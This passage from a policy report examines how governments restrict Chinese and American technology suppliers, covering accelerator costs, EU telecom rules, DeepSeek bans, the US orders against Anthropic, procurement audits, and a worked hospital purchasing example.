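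Section 5949 gives odd results for accelerators because it depends on who manufactured the chips. An Ascend 950 with a SMIC processor is covered. An Ascend 910C with a Taiwanese processor and Korean memory might not be, if none of its smaller parts came from the three companies the section names, although Huawei designed both accelerators. An American server full of Nvidia chips would break the rule if its power supply contained a one-dollar SMIC component. Tracing such parts will probably cost agencies far more than giving up Chinese accelerators, which few if any agencies want.

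The section makes more sense as a measure against dependence than against spying. Simple chips go into almost everything, and a government that let three Chinese companies supply most of them could run short in a crisis. The section is poorly suited to preventing spying because a power-control chip has no access to data, and the rule doesn't cover who writes the firmware.

### What it costs China to switch

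American buyers lose almost nothing by avoiding Chinese accelerators, but Chinese buyers lose a great deal by avoiding American ones. Epoch AI's figures for recent American and Huawei chips show that the loss per chip depends heavily on the job. Epoch assumed the price of the Huawei chip.

| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Peak calculations per second (low precision) | 13.5 quadrillion | 2 quadrillion |
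| Memory speed | 8 terabytes per second | 4 terabytes per second |
| Price | About $40,000 | About $20,000 |
| Cost of matching eight B300s in calculation | $320,000 | 54 chips, $1,080,000 |
| Cost of matching eight B300s in memory speed | $320,000 | 16 chips, $320,000 |

Training models takes a great deal of calculation, and a laboratory that does it would pay more than three times as much for Huawei chips as for Nvidia chips. An office that only uses a finished model to write text depends more on memory speed, and might pay about the same for either. In practice, Huawei chips would probably be somewhat worse value than this for both buyers, because Nvidia's software gets more out of its chips.

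They would also need more electricity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study, uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that the four AI buildings at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia can supply 286 megawatts to computers. Three were running, with about 113,000 Ascend chips that together match 81,000 H100s. If the buildings are about equal in size, that is roughly 2.6 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. An eight-chip server with Nvidia's B200 draws up to 14.3 kilowatts and does the work of about 20 H100s, or 0.7 kilowatts each. The comparison is rough because the Horinger figure includes networking and other equipment, but that equipment can't explain the whole gap. China has abundant energy, so it can supply the extra power more easily than most countries.

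Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so the share could be anywhere from 3 to 12 per cent.

More spending can't close this gap quickly, because Huawei can't make enough chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million, and since each Huawei chip is weaker, their combined computing power will be less than 4 per cent of that of Nvidia's chips. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign supplies before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stock to run out this year. SMIC's factories are running at 98 per cent of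 capacity, and even DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest chips, an analyst told Kok and colleagues.

Software is the other large drawback. Most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

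DeepSeek has since had more success running models than training them. On 1 December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial customer traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, and it published the code, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the median request received its first word in 277 milliseconds, which is fast enough for office use, even though requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (pieces of words).

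The conditions were favourable, however. About 97 per cent of the input came from a cache of already processed text, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports. Each chip handled about 930,000 input tokens a second with the cache and 26,000 without it. A hospital whose letters are all different would get speeds closer to the lower figure. DeepSeek also has some of the best engineers in the field, although other institutions that want to run the same model can now use its code, which lowers their cost of switching.

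The loss for Chinese companies that train models is already visible. Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas computing could stretch its release cycle from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, may move as much as half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, though factories may not be able to fill the orders. American export controls caused much of this disruption, so these examples overstate the harm from Beijing's own purchasing rules. But they show the risk of depending on one foreign supplier, which supports Beijing's original worry better than the alleged backdoor does.

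### What the telecom record suggests

Britain at first decided to keep Huawei out of the core of its telecom network and cap the company's share elsewhere, but the American chip rule led it to change that policy. A similar division works for accelerators. The core would include machines that hold intelligence, patient records or the ambulance dispatch system, while machines that train models on public data or serve ordinary office work would be at the edge. An institution could require a trusted designer's accelerators in the core and accept almost any at the edge, provided that the two have separate networks. This division is easier to maintain than in telecom, where 5G was moving core functions towards the masts, but it fails if staff shift sensitive work to whichever machines are free.

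A mix of suppliers protects against a shutdown or an export ban, since both would normally hit one maker's chips at a time. Mixing suppliers is expensive for training, because engineers must adapt and tune their programs for each chip. It costs less for running finished models, and DeepSeek's published code supports both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. A utility could run its essential model on one maker's chips and keep enough of another's to carry on at reduced speed. The utility should check that the two suppliers don't rely on the same factory, since TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD.

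The risk of sabotage depends most on who controls the firmware, and a data centre can try updates on a few machines first, as with robots. A contract can also require the supplier to disclose every function that reports the chip's location or can stop it, and to give notice before adding one. The inspectors in Banbury spent years trying to match Huawei's source code to its software, so a large buyer should ask for reproducible builds before it signs, while it still has some bargaining power.

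These precautions could conflict with the Chip Security Act. A chip on a closed network can't respond to a timing signal from outside, so if regulators chose timing signals to verify a chip's location, a ministry would have to connect its most sensitive machines to an outside network. A government buying American accelerators for such a site should ask the seller to agree in advance to inspections instead.

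## Setting the rule outside the United States

A German or Australian ministry buying AI usually has to choose between Chinese and American suppliers, both foreign. Governments in this position have mostly restricted Chinese products by rule. They used privacy law and industrial policy to address their dependence on American companies, and in June 2026 an American order ended their citizens' access to two leading AI models overnight.

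### Europe's telecom rules

In January 2020 the EU's governments agreed on the 5G toolbox, a voluntary set of security measures for mobile networks. It let a country keep companies from non-democratic states out of core parts of a network after a security assessment, but did not recommend a blanket ban (Fortune, 2020). Governments were to judge a supplier by its ties to its home government, its ownership, the democratic checks in its home country's law, and whether that country had a security or data protection agreement with the EU.

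Governments used the toolbox unevenly. Sweden in effect excluded some suppliers from 5G, and France gave its authorities power to refuse their equipment or approve it only for a limited time, according to BISI's *EU’s Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology*. Many others relied on non-binding guidance. The European Commission counted only ten of the 27 member states that had restricted high-risk suppliers by June 2023. Spain's interior ministry even chose Huawei to store recordings of court-ordered wiretaps.

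Germany negotiated with its operators, and in July 2024 Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica Deutschland agreed to remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace the two companies' software for managing the rest of the network, but they may keep the antennas and other radio hardware. This exemption matters because Huawei equipment was still in about 60 per cent of German 5G radio sites in late 2024, according to TNW's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear*. The deal is cheap and removes the software that someone could most easily use to switch off many masts at once, but the remaining radio units will still need Huawei's updates.

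On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed to make removal compulsory. The Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) argues that national action is not enough, because a serious incident in one country's supply chain often spreads to others. The Commission would first designate countries that raise cybersecurity concerns. The law firm CMS lists criteria for designation such as laws that make companies report software flaws to the state early, a lack of legal remedies, and hackers whom the state supports or tolerates. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, adds the country's laws on access to data.

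Suppliers based in a designated country, or controlled by that country or one of its citizens, would count as high-risk. If China were designated, a software company in Munich could count as high-risk because its owner held a Chinese passport. High-risk suppliers would automatically lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public procurement, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026).

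Orders to remove equipment would follow a separate risk assessment, which the Commission or any three member states could request. According to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the framework covers 18 critical sectors, including energy and transport. Mobile operators would have the firmest deadline, at most 36 months after the list of high-risk suppliers is published, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The worst offenders could be fined up to 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover (Clifford Chance, 2026).

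Germany and Spain opposed binding rules. Several governments also doubted that the EU had the power to adopt them, since national security belongs to the member states. The chief executives of 17 operators warned that removing the equipment could use up the money for 5G and 6G, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. The industry estimates the cost at €40 billion, about four times the Commission's figure (Udinmwen, 2026, *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more*). Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that governments have since proposed a flexible deadline based on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

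At the end of November the governments reportedly dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. Regulators would instead assess individual companies and could still ban or remove their equipment (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. The Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a text before the act can become law.

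The change will take up regulators' time, as the FCC's pursuit of suspected DJI copies did, but the new approach may hold up better in court. Estonia judged Huawei equipment a security risk after the operator Elisa Eesti applied to use it, and Elisa sued. In March 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General who advises the EU's top court, concluded that a country may exclude equipment because of who made it. But the decision "cannot be based on a general suspicion" and must assess how the operator would use the equipment, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026). Her opinion does not bind the court, but a ministry that has written such an assessment will be safer whatever the judges decide.

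Ćapeta also thought that a company forced to remove equipment is normally owed compensation only if the burden is disproportionately heavy. In June, however, a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the operator TDC NET about $12 million for removing Huawei equipment (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*). A government that orders early removal should therefore budget for compensation claims.

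### Cameras and DeepSeek

Britain and Australia restricted Chinese cameras with much less argument. In November 2022 the British government told departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the maker was subject to China's National Intelligence Law. Departments also had to disconnect such cameras from core networks and consider removing them early. The rule is narrow and sensible, because a camera in a tax office car park matters less than one inside a defence ministry. In February 2023 an opposition senator's audit found more than 900 Hikvision and Dahua devices in Australian government buildings, and the defence minister promised to remove those on his department's sites.

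Bans on DeepSeek followed within weeks of the company's sudden popularity in January 2025.

| Government | Date | Who has to comply | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | DeepSeek, for all users in Italy | The company did not explain adequately how it used personal data |
| Taiwan | January 2025 | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | Data would cross the border and could leak to China |
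| Australia | February 2025 | Federal government bodies | "Unacceptable" security risk |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Several ministries, then app stores | Leaks of official data; breaches of privacy law |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Public administration | The Chinese state could obtain the data |

South Korea produced the best evidence because its privacy regulator found an actual transfer of data, whereas the login-page finding showed only a possible one. The regulator stopped new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025 and investigated. In April it reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and had passed on the text of their prompts. Downloads resumed after the company made changes. A privacy regulator can settle a case once a company corrects its conduct, but DeepSeek cannot change the law that applies to it.

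The Czech rule was the best targeted because it left out DeepSeek models that an agency runs locally without contact with the company's servers. The American order of 2026 covers those models. Australia's home affairs minister said his government's ban on DeepSeek had nothing to do with the company's country. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on one Chinese company, since staff who paste official documents into an American chatbot also send them abroad.

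India's finance ministry was more consistent. In January 2025 it told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices, because either could compromise confidential documents. Since April 2025, India has also required camera makers from every country to submit hardware and source code to government laboratories. Officials adopted the rule largely because they were worried about Chinese cameras, but it applies equally to Hikvision and its American competitors. Manufacturers complained of delays.

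### Dependence on American cloud and AI companies

Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent of the European cloud market. American law lets officials demand data that these companies store in Europe. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French public data without French consent, though he said this had never happened.

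In July 2020, the EU's top court struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States, in a case that began with a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The judges found that American surveillance programmes went too far by European standards and that Europeans had no effective remedy in American courts. The US government then created a special court to review Europeans' complaints about surveillance, and a lower EU court upheld the replacement agreement in September 2025.

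The US government can also interrupt a service. In February 2025 it imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and in May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court as a whole. The court nonetheless decided to move to German open-source office software. In March 2025 the United States also cut off Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images for several days, to press it into peace talks.

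European governments have responded mainly by paying for alternatives. TNW's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on* mentions €180 million in EU contracts for cloud services under European control and a French instruction to move ministries from Windows to Linux. In November 2025 France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty and set up a task force to define the term, according to the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025). Ministries can also run open-weight models from the French company Mistral on their own servers.

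The EU has been much more cautious about restricting American suppliers. An early draft of its security label for cloud services would have required foreign providers to form joint ventures with European companies. After criticism, officials reduced this to a requirement to disclose details such as where the provider stores data, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme*. Disclosure helps a hospital choose a provider, but it does not stop an American court from ordering that provider to hand over data.

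### Two American orders against Anthropic

In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The government objected to these limits on its use of the models, and nobody accused Anthropic of being foreign or of hiding a backdoor.

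Such disputes can affect buyers abroad. Suppose a European army uses planning software that an American contractor built on Anthropic's models. If the Pentagon tells the contractor to drop the models, the contractor may remove them for all its customers rather than maintain two versions. The European army would then have to retest a system it was satisfied with.

The June order required Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic received the export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public launch. Anthropic's statement, reproduced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026), says the letter gave no details of the government's security concern. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026)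 reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening to be sure of complying, so American customers lost them too. Its other models kept working, and by November it was selling a newer Fable model, so the disruption was probably modest for most offices. But the directive made no exception for allies, and customers had no warning.

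An institution can keep a second model tested and ready, at moderate cost, in case it loses access to the first. Suppose a hospital uses a hosted American model to sort referral letters. If the model were cut off, clerks would have to sort the letters by hand for ten days, at $4,000 a day. Keeping a spare ready costs $8,000. On these invented figures, the spare is worth having if the chance of a cut-off is above 20 per cent. If the model helped to dispatch ambulances and each day without it cost $40,000, the spare would be worth having if the chance were above 2 per cent.

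### Whether even-handed criteria would exclude American suppliers

A rule that names China is easy to apply, but it invites retaliation and misses threats from other countries. A rule based on criteria can cover any country, and officials can remove a country that changes its laws. The difficulty is that they must also apply the criteria to the United States. The table does this using the criteria in the EU's toolbox and the Commission's proposal, and adds the use of supply as pressure as a further criterion.

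| Criterion | Chinese suppliers | American suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| The state can compel access to data | Yes | Yes |
| No effective way to resist in court | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | No for Americans; disputed for foreigners |
| Companies must report software flaws to the state | Yes, within two days, since 2021 | No general duty |
| State ownership or control | Some, such as Hikvision | Rarely, though the government took about a tenth of Intel in 2025 |
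| Record of attacks tied to the state | Yes, including Volt Typhoon | Yes, including the hacking that Edward Snowden exposed |
| Has used supply as pressure | Yes, against Skydio | Yes, against Huawei and Ukraine |

The best-documented case of a supplier rigging its products for a foreign government involves the United States. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read the messages of many of the governments that bought them. Journalists published the story in 2020, based on the agencies' own histories. None of the public cases against Huawei or DJI is nearly as well documented.

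A rule that excluded suppliers for meeting any one of the six criteria would also exclude American companies, while one that excluded only suppliers meeting all six would admit DeepSeek, because it is privately owned. A threshold of four would exclude DeepSeek and admit Microsoft, but the drafter would be choosing the number to get that result. Most of the difference comes from the criterion about courts, which is also what supporters and critics of the distinction mainly disagree about.

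### Alliance and the rule of law

In May 2019 officials from about 30 countries, most of them American allies, met in Prague and recommended that governments buying 5G equipment consider the supplier's home country, including its system of government and whether it has security agreements with the buyer's country. On this view, the same legal power is less dangerous in a state with independent judges. Supporters can point to Anthropic's injunction and to Microsoft's court victory over data stored in Dublin.

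Supporters also argue that an American president who sabotaged the power grids or phone networks of allies such as Germany and Japan would hurt the American troops stationed there, who depend on them. China has no troops in those countries, and in a war over Taiwan it might want the networks to fail.

China rejects the distinction. At a World Trade Organization meeting in June 2026, it called "non-technical risks" an arbitrary basis for the EU's proposal, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). A Chinese trade promotion body asked for technology-neutral rules instead, according to Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026). The complaint is fair when a government claims to have found a flaw but has not. It fails as a general principle because tests cannot cover later updates.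 China does not follow the principle either, since it has told its state-funded data centres to avoid foreign AI chips.

European critics have a stronger case. American courts protect Americans better than foreigners, which was the central point of the 2020 judgment. An alliance can also weaken faster than a hospital can replace its software. In January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs to make Denmark give up Greenland, although he soon withdrew the threat. Five months later the Commerce Department's directive applied equally to a Danish doctor and a Chinese officer.

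An alliance is a good reason to trust a foreign supplier not to commit sabotage, where motive matters most. It is a much weaker reason to expect a service to continue, because Washington has cut off an ally's supply for its own reasons, without wishing the ally harm. The case is mixed for spying, because allies spy on each other, but an ally is less likely to use what it learns to prepare an attack. Germany can therefore reasonably refuse Chinese control software for its power grid and accept an American product. The alliance does not give it a comparable reason to let a ministry depend on a single American AI service that could stop suddenly.

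Many governments are allied with neither the United States nor China, so this argument does not help them choose. Chinese equipment is also often cheaper. These governments gain more from testing every supplier, as India does, and buying from both countries than from copying an American list.

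## Writing and running the rule: scope, exceptions, isolation, removal and review

Most of the people who apply a rule on foreign technology are buyers in hospitals, police forces and ministries, or suppliers filling in forms, and few are lawyers or security specialists. The best evidence of how well they apply such rules comes from section 889, the American ban on equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, because auditors have twice searched for the banned products.

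### What auditors found

The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items, Putting Customers at Risk* (2023) covers the contracts and online catalogue through which federal agencies buy commercial goods. GSA relied mainly on suppliers to certify that they sold nothing banned, and on a program that searched the catalogue for suspicious keywords about every three months. From November 2018 to February 2022 the program flagged 2,787 items, of which specialists judged 32 to be banned. All 23 suppliers of those 32 items had certified that they sold nothing banned.

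Removal was slow. One supplier took 140 days to delete a banned product from its price list, although its contract allowed 30. Ten of the 32 items came back under slightly different part numbers, which the program did not recognize. An official later said that only two of the ten still contained banned software. GSA did not look for products from the named companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, of which more than 400 are known, until two and a half years after the ban began. It also had no procedure for warning agencies that had already bought a banned item.

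GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026) covers banned equipment already in use at six departments. Four found none on their networks. The Energy Department found one possible device, and the Pentagon found three, which it cut off from outside access while it arranged to remove them. The searches were incomplete. The Pentagon scanned only the edge of its network, and GAO asked the departments to search only for the five named companies, not their affiliates, for which no authoritative list exists.

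In 2019 the Pentagon ran a wider search of its buildings for cameras and recorders from the five companies, their affiliates and several other firms that had admitted selling some banned products. It found about 1,500 on its network, of which little more than 300 came from the five companies. A search for only the five companies' names could therefore have missed as many as four in five. Officials discussed what to do with the devices but gave up in 2021 because they could not agree. In 2025 they did not know whether anyone still used another 1,000 or so devices that were not on the main network, though one official thought most had probably worn out.

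### Drafting the rule, step by step

The Pentagon's survey sorted cameras by where and how people used them, a method worth copying. It asked whether each device was on the main network and whether it was in a space with restricted access. Two yeses meant high risk, one meant significant risk and none meant moderate risk. Robots and medical equipment need a third question, whether anyone could be hurt if the product stopped or worked incorrectly. Sorting is useful only if the rule attaches a consequence to each class and names an official who must act on it. The Pentagon did neither, which delayed action on its high-risk cameras while officials discussed them.

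The drafter can then define the product. GSA's June draft of its AI clause applied whenever a language model "processed" government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) points out that other programs often clean or sort data before it reaches the model, and that the draft left unclear whether this counted as processing. The coalition represents suppliers, who gain from a narrow definition, but it is right that vague wording leads cautious officials to put a clause into every contract. It proposed that the buyer record in writing why the clause applies, which would be useful under any definition.

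The FCC had to rewrite its definition of power inverters within weeks. According to Morrison Foerster, the new text takes its description of grid-connected inverters from an existing technical standard and makes clear that it covers wired as well as wireless connections. Using an existing standard is safer than writing new wording because engineers already know how to apply it. A drafter can also test a definition by asking three buyers who had no part in writing it to classify 20 real products. If they disagree about more than one or two, the definition needs more work.

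Which parts the definition should cover depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A rule against spying or sabotage needs to cover parts that store data, send it or accept new software, but not motors or screws. A rule against dependence should cover any part with only one source, even a motor. For AI models, the definition need only cover the named company's own services and copies of its models, altered or not.

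The next choice is between a ban, an approved list and conditions of use, and one rule can use all three for different classes. A ban is the simplest to explain and check. It suits uses where a single failure would do grave damage that no precaution can prevent, such as the control software of a power grid. An approved list suits small buyers such as rural fire services, which cannot take a drone apart to inspect it, but a government has to pay for the testing and approve enough products to cover the jobs people do. Conditions let an institution keep a cheaper or better product if it has staff who can enforce them.

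Some buyers will need an exception whatever the rule says. The Justice Department uses some of the banned companies' phones abroad because no others work on the local networks. It has a waiver from the Director of National Intelligence, keeps the phones off its own systems and tells agents not to discuss sensitive operations on them. This exception is a good example to follow because it has a stated reason, a limited use and precautions.

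The rule should also state who may rely on an exception. GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts, decided that one agency's section 889 waiver does not cover another agency's purchase, according to PubKGroup, a publisher of procurement news. This stops exceptions from spreading, but it makes every agency repeat the same work. A better rule would let a second agency reuse the technical assessment but still require it to justify its own use.

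Large companies can manage any waiver procedure. Intel has obtained a waiver for foreign-made factory robots, according to the headline of TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. A district hospital has no regulatory lawyers, so its waiver application should fit on two pages and get an answer within a fixed time.

For equipment already installed, the rule should begin with a search, and GAO's audit shows that no single method is enough. Network scans miss anything that isn't connected, purchase records may not show where a device is now, and walking through the buildings takes a lot of staff time. Only the Pentagon reported a walk-through, which found far more devices than any later scan. After the search, the owner should immediately isolate everything it found, remove equipment from the most sensitive places first, and let the rest wear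 out. Section 889 relied almost entirely on equipment wearing out, which cost little but took years. Five of the six departments now also have tools that detect or block a banned device when someone plugs it in, so the search is ongoing.

Governments should fund replacement when they order removal. The removal deadline could run from the day the ministry certifies that a tested substitute is on sale and the funds are available, instead of from a date legislators guess in advance. Institutions then have no reason to request extensions in bulk. A slow ministry can delay the whole programme, so the law should also set a final date for certification.

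A review date forces officials to look again, as the Pentagon had to when its drone exemptions were about to expire. The default if nobody acts by that date matters more than the date. Exceptions should lapse, so that users have to apply again. The ban should probably continue until the review is finished, since buyers who expect it to lapse will put off replacing banned equipment. At the review, the ministry should publish how many exceptions it granted, how much replacements cost, and whether inspections found anything. If one purchase in ten needs an exception, either the rule is too broad or suitable substitutes aren't available.

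Keeping all such bans in one place also helps. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 40* (Manning, 2026) describes how American officials merged 14 contract provisions and clauses into four, covering subjects such as Kaspersky, TikTok and drones. A small supplier can now read most of its duties in one clause. However, the memo lets each contracting officer decide whether to change the terms of existing contracts, so two offices may hold the same supplier to different wording for some time.

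### Conditions that can replace a ban

In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted how hospitals used a suspect Chinese product, the Contec CMS8000, which shows a patient's heartbeat and blood pressure. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), the monitor contained a backdoor and sent patients' data out of the hospital once it was online. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* adds that the backdoor might let an outsider run code on the monitor and change its settings. The FDA knew of no injury or attack. It told hospitals to unplug the network cable, switch off any wireless connection and read the monitor only at the bedside, and to stop using any monitor that couldn't work this way. In July, Contec issued a patch that removed the networking.

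Hospitals thus kept equipment they had paid for, but staff could no longer watch its readings from another room. The FDA had authorized only a wired version but learned that some monitors on sale also had Wi-Fi or cellular connections. A hospital that only unplugged the network cable might therefore have left its monitor online.

Six conditions recur in official advice, and each leaves some harm open.

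| Condition | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No internet link | Leaks to the maker, remote commands, surprise updates | Attacks over Bluetooth or a hidden radio; functions set to start on a date; known flaws that nobody repairs |
| Buyer controls updates | Sudden sabotage of every device at once | Hostile code that behaves well during the trial |
| Separate network | Intruders moving from the device to other systems | Misuse of the device itself; leaks, if it can still reach the internet |
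| Local storage | Routine copies on the maker's servers | Theft of the device or its memory card; remote logins |
| Logging | Nothing directly, but it reveals unexpected traffic | Whatever happens before someone reads the log; the content of encrypted messages |
| Lists of components | Nothing directly, but they show which devices contain a newly found flaw | Parts the maker omits; hidden functions in a part on the list |

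None of them helps if the maker stops supplying batteries or repairs.

CISA's *UAS Cybersecurity* gives drone operators advice close to this table. It tells them to turn on Local Data Mode, avoid live streaming, keep drone equipment off the main network and check logs periodically. It also tells them to delete pictures and flight records from the drone after copying them, and to remove its memory card before storing it. Most of this is sound, but Local Data Mode is a setting built by the drone's maker, and OnDefend found that it did not cut the whole controller off from the internet. Where the product allows it, drafters should prefer conditions that the buyer enforces from outside, with a firewall or by leaving out the SIM card.

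In May 2025, the National Security Agency, CISA and several allied agencies advised operators of AI systems to record where their data came from and to use digital signatures to detect changes. For a downloaded model, this means checking before each installation that the file's hash matches that of the tested file. As with drone firmware, this check does not protect the buyer from the developer, so the buyer should also limit what the model can do.

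Component lists deserve more attention than they get. When researchers publish a flaw in OpenSSL, for example, a utility with a list for every device can find the affected ones in an afternoon instead of having to ask each maker. But Homeland Security officials told GAO that manufacturers were reluctant to reveal their supply chains. Buyers should therefore demand the list before they sign, while the supplier still wants the contract, and open a sample device to check the list.

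A rule that requires logging should specify who reads the logs, how often, and whom that person notifies of a problem. At the African Union, technicians reportedly took several years to notice the nightly data transfers to Shanghai.

### How such rules go wrong

| Failure | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined terms | Officials apply the rule to everything, to be safe | GSA's June draft did not say when a model "processed" data |
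| Deadlines before substitutes exist | Users ask for extensions or do without | A third of American carriers had trouble getting replacement equipment as their deadline neared |
| Exceptions that become routine | Waivers are renewed as soon as they run out | The intelligence director's section 889 waivers got two more years on expiry |
| Relabelled products | The same device appears under another name | Aventura, an American company, sold the Treasury Chinese cameras as its own |
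| Unfunded removal | Banned equipment stays in service | Congress at first paid for about 40 per cent of carriers' approved costs |
| Certificates nobody checks | Every supplier declares itself clean | All 23 suppliers of banned items in GSA's catalogue had done so |

PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reported that the waiver extension would last until the end of the 2022 fiscal year. The extension may have been justified, since some contractors worked in countries where Huawei ran the only network. But contractors have little reason to look for other equipment if they expect a waiver to continue.

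Relabelling is the hardest failure to catch from records alone. The Contec monitor was also sold as the Epsimed MN-120, but the FDA's notice gives a device identifier only for the Contec. A hospital with only the Epsimed version that searched its records for the Contec identifier would have found nothing and concluded that it was safe. Someone has to inspect the machines, or at least check which company's servers they try to contact.

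### One hospital and three offers

Suppose a public hospital in Europe has to decide on three purchases in the same month: four robots from a Chinese company to carry linen and medicines between wards, a Chinese open-weight model that its IT department wants for drafting discharge letters, and a server with two American accelerators to run the model. No law forbids any of these purchases, so the hospital must judge for itself. The prices, damages and percentages in this example are assumptions and cover five years.

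The robots belong in the highest class because they would be on a network, would enter restricted areas and could hurt someone. Recent history is a reason to be careful with any brand. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) describes a flaw in the online management system of Pudu, a Chinese maker whose robots work in restaurants and hospitals. The system checked that a user had logged in but not that the robot was theirs, so any user could send any robot anywhere. The researcher at first accused Pudu of ignoring the report, but later accepted that the company had not received the early emails. Pudu fixed the flaw within 17 days of the first email.

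American robots have had comparable trouble. In 2022 researchers found five flaws in the TUG hospital robot made by Aethon of Pittsburgh. Anyone with a laptop in a hospital lobby could have watched through the robots' cameras, according to Science Times (2022). IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots* (2022) reports that Aethon repaired the flaws and said nobody had exploited them. A separate network would have kept out the visitor in the lobby, but not the commands sent through Pudu's system, which arrived over a connection the hospital trusted. The hospital therefore needs a separate network whichever robot it buys, so it leaves the network's cost out of the comparison. For the Chinese robots it also needs proof that they can work without the maker's servers.

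The model will have access to patients' records, but a doctor reads and signs every letter. The server holds the same records and, like any server, has a management controller that outsiders might attack.

| | Four Chinese robots | Chinese model | Server with American accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $80,000 | Free | $80,000 |
| Extra cost of avoiding it | $100,000 for other robots | $40,000 for a weaker model and more corrections | $170,000 for doing without |
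| Cost of conditions | $25,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Net cost of avoiding it | $75,000 | $30,000 | $160,000 |
| Damage if the worst happens | $1.5 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Share of the risk left under the conditions | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Break-even chance of the worst | 25% | 30% | Over 100% |

The method used for the fire service's drones gives a break-even chance for the robots of $75,000 ÷ (20% × $1.5 million), or 25 per cent. The hospital should pay for other robots only if it thinks an attack through the maker is at least that likely within five years, and few hospitals would think so.

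The server's figure is higher because the calculation assumes the hospital would otherwise have no server. If no European company sells a suitable one, and the letters save $50,000 of staff time a year, a ban on foreign accelerators would cost the hospital $170,000, which is five years of savings ($250,000) less the server's $80,000 price. Under these conditions, no probability of sabotage would justify that loss, so a rule against every foreign maker would only harm this hospital.

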